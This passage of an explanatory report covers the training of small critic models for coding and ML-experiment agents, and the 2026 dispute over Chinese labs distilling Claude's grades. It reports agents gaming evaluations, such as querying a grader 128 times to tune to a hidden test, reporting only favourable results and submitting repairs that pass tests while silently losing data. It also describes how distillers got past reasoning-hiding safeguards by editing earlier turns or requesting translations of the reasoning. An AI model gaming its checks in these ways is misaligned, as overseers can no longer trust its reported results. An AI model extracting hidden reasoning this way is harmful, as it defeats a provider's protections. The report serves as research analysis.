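They also gave the smaller student a second training stage with DPO. The student wrote ten critiques at each point, and Claude chose the best and worst based on whether the guidance was correct and clear. This stage also relied on Claude's judgment instead of test results.

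### Success rates and costs

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. An agent solves an issue if its fix passes hidden tests for the reported bug and for the rest of the program. The table shows the percentage of issues solved.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | 4B after copying | 4B after copying and DPO | 8B after copying | Claude as critic |
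|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 | 38.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 | – |
| GLM-4.7-Flash 30B | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.6 | – |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 31.4 | – |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 28.2 | 29.4 | – |

Trained critics helped all six agents, although most of the agents were far larger than the critics. Only the two Qwen agents also worked with Claude, the teacher. With those agents, the students in the last two student columns produced 28–34% of the gain that Claude did. All the critics' scores are slightly inflated because each is the better of two results, one with comments every 5 steps and one with comments every 10.

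Some of the benefit came from getting the agent to submit a repair at all. On its own, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted one in 36% of runs. With the 8-billion-parameter student, it did so in 83%, but the share of submitted repairs that worked fell from 60% to 45%. Even the untrained critic raised this agent's success rate by 8 percentage points.

The student also made the whole system cheaper. These are average costs per task for agent and critic together, based on the prices of hosted models:

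| Agent | No critic | 8B student | Claude as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | $0.05 | $0.04 | $0.27 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | $0.08 | $0.03 | $0.17 |

Qwen3-Next needed fewer steps with the student's advice, which saved more than the critic cost. Each solved task cost about 40 cents without a critic, 12 cents with the student and 45 cents with Claude. The student is therefore the better choice if only cost matters, but Qwen3-Next solves about 50% more tasks with Claude's advice than with the student's.

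### What the student learned from Claude

After learning to copy Claude, the student agreed well with it about which errors an agent was making, with an average F1 score of 0.74, and 0.91 for repeated steps. Nobody checked whether the errors were real, so the F1 score can't show whether the student also misses errors that Claude misses. The student learned to recognise when Claude objects more than to work out what the agent should do next. Gandhi and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro assess a sample of 132 critiques, and it rated 67% of Claude's guidance as both correct and specific, but only 29% of the student's. Another 53% of the student's guidance pointed in the right direction but was too vague, and 18% was wrong.

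When Claude's advice could include code, Qwen3 32B solved 40.6% of the tasks instead of 26.8%, partly because Claude was doing the agent's work. In a sample of 50 tasks, the agent copied more than 30% of its repair from Claude's comments in 23 cases, compared with one when the prompt ruled out code.

Students trained on the detailed comments did slightly worse than those trained on the restricted ones, solving 12.6% of tasks versus 13.8% with Qwen3 32B, and 24.6% versus 25.2% with Qwen3-Next. Gandhi and colleagues argue that a small model can learn to give general guidance but not to write the repairs. That is plausible, but the differences are only six and three tasks out of 500 and could be due to chance. The trained student also didn't always keep to general guidance, and in one published case it names the file and line of the suspected problem.

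### Judging an experiment before running it

Bai and colleagues' critic works with agents that improve a machine-learning solution. An agent proposes a change, writes the code, trains and tests the result, and keeps the change if the score rises. Each trial can take a lot of computing, so discarding bad ideas early helps. The critic reads the task and short descriptions of the current and proposed solutions, then predicts whether the score will rise, stay the same or fall. Another model writes these descriptions from the code and leaves out any claims about how well the idea should work.

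The critic reasons with what Bai and colleagues call a soft rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 writes criteria for each task, and the critic must compare the two solutions on every criterion, but it can choose how to weight and combine them.

In one example, the task is to find organs in medical scans. The current solution relies on where organs usually lie, and the proposal is to train a neural network from scratch. A critic without a rubric rejected the proposal because a network could overfit such a small data set. A critic with a rubric gave 40% of the weight to capturing differences between patients and 30% to drawing accurate boundaries, and it predicted a big improvement despite that risk.

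Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed and implemented the ideas for the training data, and the labels came from running them. About 11,000 examples with critiques were used for imitation training and 1,500 for testing. Both sets used five labels: big, medium or small improvement, tie, and loss. The thresholds depended partly on how much other ideas had improved the same starting solution. Another 15,500 examples, with results but no critiques, were used for reinforcement learning. They were split equally among improvements, ties and losses.

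### Critiques written with knowledge of the outcome

Copying made a 9-billion-parameter student more accurate than Gemini, its teacher. This was possible because the measured results determined which of Gemini's critiques the student saw, and in many cases Gemini knew something about the result when it wrote them. The procedure had three steps:

1. Gemini critiqued each idea eight times without seeing the result. If any critique predicted the correct label, one such critique went into the data. This worked for 44.4% of the ideas.
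2. If all eight were wrong, Gemini learned that its most frequent answer was incorrect and tried eight more times. This supplied critiques for another 31.6%.
3. For the remaining 23.9%, Gemini saw the result and had to write reasoning that led to it.

Every critique in the training data ended with the correct label, and Gemini wrote more than half of them after being given a hint or the answer. The student model copied Gemini's style of reasoning but not its actual predictions.

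As with DeepCritic's filter, some critiques could have passed by luck. Random guessing among five labels would succeed within eight attempts for 83% of the ideas, but Gemini succeeded for only 44.4%, so its eight critiques of an idea must usually have given much the same answer.

The critiques written after a hint have the same problem as some of the training data for SelFee and RM-R1, which is that the teacher had extra information the student won't have when it judges new work. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes how seeing the answer biases a model's reasoning towards that answer. Telling the model not to rely on the answer made this worse.

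In a later experiment, Bai and colleagues gave a trained critic the measured results so that it could write better critiques for a copy of itself to learn from. One idea it critiqued was a new way to compress a language model, which lowered the model's prediction error, measured as perplexity, from 5.04 to 4.99. Without the result, the critic predicted a tie and said the new method discards useful information. With the result, it said the method protects the most important parts of the model and cited the two perplexity values as support. Bai and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't validate this explanation. A copy trained on such critiques could learn to explain results with more confidence than the evidence allows.

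Bai and colleagues didn't train a version of the 9-billion-parameter student without hindsight critiques, so it is unclear whether those critiques helped or hurt. Copying Gemini raised the student's accuracy by 18 points on the kind of ideas that Gemini had predicted unaided, and by 9 points on the kind where Gemini had needed to see the result.

### Accuracy on the held-out ideas

The table shows how often each critic correctly predicted whether an idea would improve the score. The last three columns group the test ideas by how much help Gemini needed to write a critique with the correct label.

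| Critic | All 1,500 ideas | No help | Hint | Result shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, untrained | 54.3% | 74.8% | 46.6% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, untrained | 49.9% | 54.2% | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B after copying | 62.4% | 72.0% | 61.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B after reinforcement learning | 66.7% | 72.4% | 65.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.5 35B after reinforcement learning | 68.5% | 74.0% | 67.0% | 64.4% |

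The test puts Gemini at a disadvantage. It contains about 500 ideas from each group, and Gemini had already failed to predict two thirds of them in eight attempts, compared with 56% in the original data. On the ideas it had predicted unaided, Gemini still beat the 9-billion-parameter student. If the groups are weighted by their original shares, Gemini scores about 58% and the student 64% after copying and 68% after reinforcement learning, so the make-up of the test explains only part of the student's lead.

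A more serious problem is that a critic could do fairly well without judging anything. In the data from which the test came, 58.4% of ideas improved the score, so always predicting an improvement would be right about 58% of the time. Two versions of the judge DeepSeek-GRM scored 58.4% and 58.5%. Both also chose the correct exact label 25.3% of the time, and 25.4% of ideas were big improvements, so they probably called nearly every idea a big improvement. The student's 62.4% after copying is only about 4 points better than always predicting an improvement.

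Bai and colleagues also report F1 scores for predicting improvements. If 58.4% of the test ideas were improvements, F1 and accuracy together reveal roughly how each critic handled good and bad ideas:

| Critic | Improvements it approved | Other ideas it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, untrained | 58% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 9B after copying | 78% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 9B after reinforcement learning | 88% | 36% |
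| Qwen3.5 35B after reinforcement learning | 83% | 49% |

By this estimate, the smaller student beat its teacher only by approving more of the good ideas. It was worse than Gemini at spotting the bad ones, and reinforcement learning made it slightly worse. The larger student rejected about as many bad ideas as Gemini and approved far more good ones.

Reinforcement learning used GRPO, with a reward of +1 if the critic correctly predicted a rise, tie or fall and −1 otherwise. The rubric mattered mainly at this stage. After copying, the student with a rubric predicted the direction correctly in 55.6% of cases and the student without one in 54.6%. After reinforcement learning, the student with a rubric reached 60.7%, while the other fell to 40.3% as its analyses became shorter and more superficial. Having to compare the solutions on every criterion apparently made it harder to skip the analysis.

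Newer general-purpose models may need less training for this job. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five models on 269 ideas for eight small machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of the score change for 82% of the ideas, Claude Fable 5.1 for 78% and GPT-6 Astra for 76%. These figures aren't comparable with Gemini's 54.3%, because the models saw the actual code changes and the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to be plausible changes that would lower the score. But they make it doubtful that a trained 9-billion-parameter critic would still beat the best general model. Bansal and colleagues also found no sign that models overrated their own ideas, which is some reassurance about using Gemini both to propose and to screen ideas.

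### How many experiments the critic saved

Bai and colleagues measured the saving while training a model to propose better ideas. The model earned a reward when an idea improved the score, and checking this normally requires running every idea. Instead, the critic judged each idea 16 times. If at least 13 verdicts agreed, the majority verdict set the reward. Otherwise, the researchers ran the idea.

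Only 36.3% of the ideas needed a run. With a budget of 10,000 runs, training could therefore continue for about 110 steps instead of 40, covering 2.75 times as many ideas. The 9-billion-parameter proposer trained with the critic averaged 25.2 on a set of 29 machine-learning tasks, compared with 19.6 for one trained without it for the same number of runs. The critic reduced the number of runs needed per idea, but not necessarily the total computing, because it wrote 16 critiques for each idea.

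The evidence that the critic can identify which ideas need a run is harder to interpret. On the test set, the rule selected about 30% of ideas for a run and caught about 70% of the critic's errors. If a third of the critic's verdicts are wrong, as its accuracy suggests, almost 80% of its verdicts on those ideas would have to be wrong. Majority voting may reduce the number of errors, but Bai and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the combined verdicts.

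The critic can also improve results when the number of runs stays the same. In a separate experiment, Gemini proposed 16 ideas at a time and a critic chose one to run, with 30 runs per task for every version. The average score was 38.8 without a critic, 39.9 with Gemini as critic, 39.2 with the untrained 9-billion-parameter model and 41.5 with the trained one. The biggest gain was on language-model tasks, where the score rose from 18.0 to 32.6, but the untrained critic did just as well there.

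### A coding critic rewarded for predicting test results

Test results can also serve as a reward for critics of code. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to read a coding agent's whole run and predict whether the repair passes its tests. For the copying stage, GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed run on the same issue and explained what made the difference. As with many of Gemini's critiques, the teacher had more information than the student would have. Reinforcement learning used about 109,000 further runs with test results.

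| Training | Accuracy | Successful runs approved | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| Copying | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

About 66% of the test runs succeeded, so after copying, the student was no more accurate than a critic that approves everything. But the student had learned to find failures, which the untrained model almost never did. Reinforcement learning then removed many false alarms, but the student hardly got better at finding failures and still approved 36% of failed runs. Hu and Chong didn't test GPT-5.5 as a critic and haven't yet assessed the quality of the student's explanations.

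### Flaws that a successful run doesn't reveal

The three critics have different blind spots because their training rewards different things.

| Critic's task | Reward after the copying stage | What the reward ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a coding agent | Claude prefers the critique | Errors that Claude also overlooks |
| Predict whether a repair passes its tests | The prediction is right | Bad code that passes |
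| Predict whether an idea raises a score | The prediction is right | Higher scores without a better solution |

An agent might repair a program that crashes on some dates by making it ignore every error. The tests would then pass, but the program would silently lose data. A critic rewarded for predicting test results should approve this repair, since it would lose reward for rejecting it. Gandhi and colleagues' critic could object, but it probably wouldn't, because its 12 categories mostly concern how the agent works, and its teacher was prompted to recommend submission once the agent had checked that a repair works.

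Such cases are common. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Even after adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected repairs by people, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests. Some rejected repairs had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The agents date from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, so newer ones may do better.

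A good result can also come from a poor process. *AgentLens* (2026) classifies 10.7% of passing runs on 47 of the benchmark's tasks as lucky, with rates from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. Claude's comments could in principle teach a student model to notice such runs, because they cover the agent's behavior and Gandhi and colleagues didn't select them by outcome.

In machine learning, an agent can raise its score by exploiting the test. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports severe cases in 5 of 12 pilot tasks, such as agents reporting only favourable results or using information from the test data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent whose program queried the grader 128 times to find the settings that scored best on the hidden test. The measured improvement was largely an artefact of that search.

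To prevent tampering, Bai and colleagues used some tasks in which an agent could edit only a marked part of the program and scored zero if it changed anything else. But a score can be misleading even without tampering. In one of their tasks, the agent tries to design a better component for image classifiers, and its score is the highest test accuracy reached at any point during training. An idea that makes accuracy fluctuate more can raise that maximum without producing a better classifier, and a critic that predicts the higher score still earns its full reward.

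## The 2026 dispute over copying Claude's grading

Essays and advice can't be graded by running tests, so developers often rely on a strong model to grade them. In 2026, grades from Claude became part of a dispute between American and Chinese AI companies. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. OpenAI had sent a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee 11 days earlier, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

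### The grading requests

Anthropic made the accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total. Some were requests for Claude to grade work by a rubric, which made it serve as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Others targeted Claude's reasoning or were requests for censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic reported no grading requests from Moonshot or MiniMax, whose far larger campaigns focused on coding and software tool use. It didn't say how many grading requests there were or whose answers Claude graded.

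DeepSeek also prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Gemini wrote some of Bai and colleagues' training critiques in much the same way, reasoning towards a result it had already seen.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in attributing each campaign to a particular company. It generally based this on matching IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to specific researchers. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

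### How grades can train a model

A developer can use Claude's grades directly to train its own model. The model writes several answers to a question, Claude scores them, and the scores serve as rewards, as in GRPO. This requires Claude to respond throughout the training run. Alternatively, the developer can collect the grades first, then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers or pair good answers with bad ones for DPO.

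The other option is to train a separate judge on Claude's grades, much as Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus on GPT-4's grades. Once trained, the judge can run without access to Claude.

The two options need very different amounts of data. If a model writes eight answers per question, 150,000 grades cover only 18,750 questions. But 150,000 grades would be plenty to train a judge, since Prometheus was trained on 100,000 examples and Auto-J on only 4,396. Anthropic didn't establish which option DeepSeek chose, or whether the grades influenced any model it released.

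### Criticism and replies

Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, gave the most detailed independent criticism in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He called 150,000 samples barely enough for a substantive experiment and expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He thought DeepSeek was probably experimenting with rubrics and considered a live training run extremely unlikely because the requests came through so many separate accounts. He took the other two campaigns more seriously, estimating that they yielded 150–400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning sets.

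Lambert's argument about scale is convincing for a model that learns from Claude's answers, but weaker for a judge, which needs far fewer examples. He also argued that reinforcement learning limits what a developer can gain from another company's model, because the student has to generate its own text. Grading largely avoids that limit because the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them. But earlier distilled judges did much worse on unfamiliar work than on their own tests, so the benefit to DeepSeek may well have been small.

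None of the three companies appears to have answered the February post publicly. In July, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model, a Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained K3 in the 15 days between the two releases. The joke doesn't address the February accusation, which concerned earlier Claude models. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reports that AI experts objected that the officials had offered too little evidence and that a model's output isn't copyrighted.

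China's Ministry of Commerce responded in September to a later US advisory. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson who called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate but objects to covert, large-scale copying without permission.

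### More grading in the September report

Anthropic described further campaigns in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). The periods in the table differ, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Grading that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | None |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | None |
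| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | None |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Judging model outputs, scoring and filtering training data |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Judging the quality of some answers |

Zhipu also had Claude Opus 4.6 grade another closed American model's answers to hacking challenges, but Anthropic didn't report that anyone had trained a separate judge.

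DeepSeek's July traffic averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, nearly six times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Lambert's remark about the small scale therefore no longer holds for DeepSeek's overall use of Claude. But Anthropic says DeepSeek was also secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude, so DeepSeek may not have used all of these exchanges for training.

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. At least one detail is doubtful, because the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither model was public before August 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse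 Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation.

### Making outputs less useful for training

Anthropic's main countermeasure is to hide Claude's full reasoning and show only a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu, 2026) reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

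Some developers got around this by editing the conversation before the reasoning, or by asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic now prevents new accounts from editing that earlier text when they use its latest models, and it uses classifiers to block attempts to extract the reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has again charged for blocked requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

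These measures probably protect Claude's grades much less than its reasoning. A score and its written critique are the answer the customer requested, so Anthropic can't hide them without making Claude useless as a judge. Anthropic can look for large numbers of repetitive requests across coordinated accounts, but a research group comparing models also sends the same rubric thousands of times.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend another approach, which is to subtly alter the responses to suspected distillers. Suppose a provider's verdicts on pairs of answers are all correct, but it secretly reverses a random share $e$ of them. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average difference in reward between the better and the worse answer falls from 2 to

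$$2(1-2e)$$

If the provider reverses 10% of the verdicts, the difference is still 1.6, so training continues in the right direction with a weaker signal. A consistent distortion, such as a preference for longer answers, would do more lasting damage because the student would learn it. But if the provider wrongly suspected a legitimate researcher, they would also get bad grades without knowing it.

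Anthropic briefly planned a hidden intervention of this kind for a different purpose. Willison (2026) quotes the June system card for Claude Fable 5, in which the company announced that it would quietly make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers protested. According to the system card, users could see Anthropic's interventions against distillation.

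### Laws and cooperation since February

The House has passed a bill that would use export controls and sanctions on foreign offenders to deter the theft of American AI models, according to Huxiu's *“对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛”* (2026). The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to pass it. Huxiu also reports a White House memorandum that treats foreign distillation campaigns as a national security threat. Existing laws are hard to apply because suspects are often abroad and because a company suing over trade secrets would have to show how particular outputs led to a rival's abilities.

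Companies cooperate mostly by sharing warnings. In February, Anthropic was already sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, and the September advisory recommends such exchanges across the industry. In October, Anthropic was still urging other developers to build defences, since distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model, so the industry seems to have had no common standard by then.

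### Terms of use and data licences

Someone who builds an open critic can run into the same restrictions even without using fraudulent accounts. In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says that using Claude to develop competing models violates its terms of service. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 also prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models, but made an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customer didn't distribute them. A private judge that only assigns scores might have qualified for this exception, but releasing its weights would have ruled it out. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini models also barred developers from using the service to build competing models. Companies revise such terms often, so a developer needs to check the current version.

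It is unclear whether a small critic competes with the general model that taught it, although customers also pay Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the work that critics do. Lambert writes that academics and open-model developers worried a lot about these rules in 2022 and 2023, but that this worry faded during 2024 and no company had acted against a smaller developer. Research groups have openly named Claude and GPT models as teachers of their critics. This suggests that the legal risk to a university group has been low, but not that the companies permit the practice.

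A licence on a published data set doesn't fully solve the problem, because publishers can grant only the rights they have. The Prometheus group, for instance, attached a notice to its data sets saying that the generated data is subject to OpenAI's terms of use. Someone who downloads the data may never have accepted those terms, and if the text isn't copyrighted, it is unclear what OpenAI could enforce against them. A company that plans to sell a critic trained on such data should get legal advice or written permission from the teacher's developer.

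### Choosing a teacher for an open critic

Staying within a closed model's terms is simplest when the critic stays private and the provider has agreed to the use. Permission to release the critic's weights is harder to get, because anyone could then run the critic instead of paying for the closed model.

Using a teacher with public weights avoids most of these restrictions, but the developer still has to check its licence. DeepSeek released R1 in 2025 under terms that explicitly allow distillation, while Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using outputs to improve other language models.

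An open teacher may now be nearly as good as a closed one, at least for judging. On JudgeBench, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came within about three points of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best closed model tested, though under somewhat different rules.

An open-weight teacher may still pass on a closed model's preferences. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, a critic taught by one of these models could overrate Claude's answers without training on Claude's text. Li and colleagues found that a judge's bias towards its student's answers remained almost as strong after a second round of copying. A developer who wants an independent judge of Claude should therefore test for this bias even when the teacher is open-weight.

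Human and outcome labels depend least on a teacher model, but human critiques are expensive. At the 8 dollars per example quoted to Shepherd's developers, 100,000 critiques would cost 800,000 dollars, about 200 times what Zhu and colleagues spent on GPT-4's judgments for JudgeLM. Outcome labels are much cheaper where a program can check the work. DeepCritic combined an open teacher with human or outcome labels, so it needed no closed model. For essays and advice, which a program can't check, a developer can use an open teacher for most critiques and pay people to critique the cases where that teacher is likely to be wrong.
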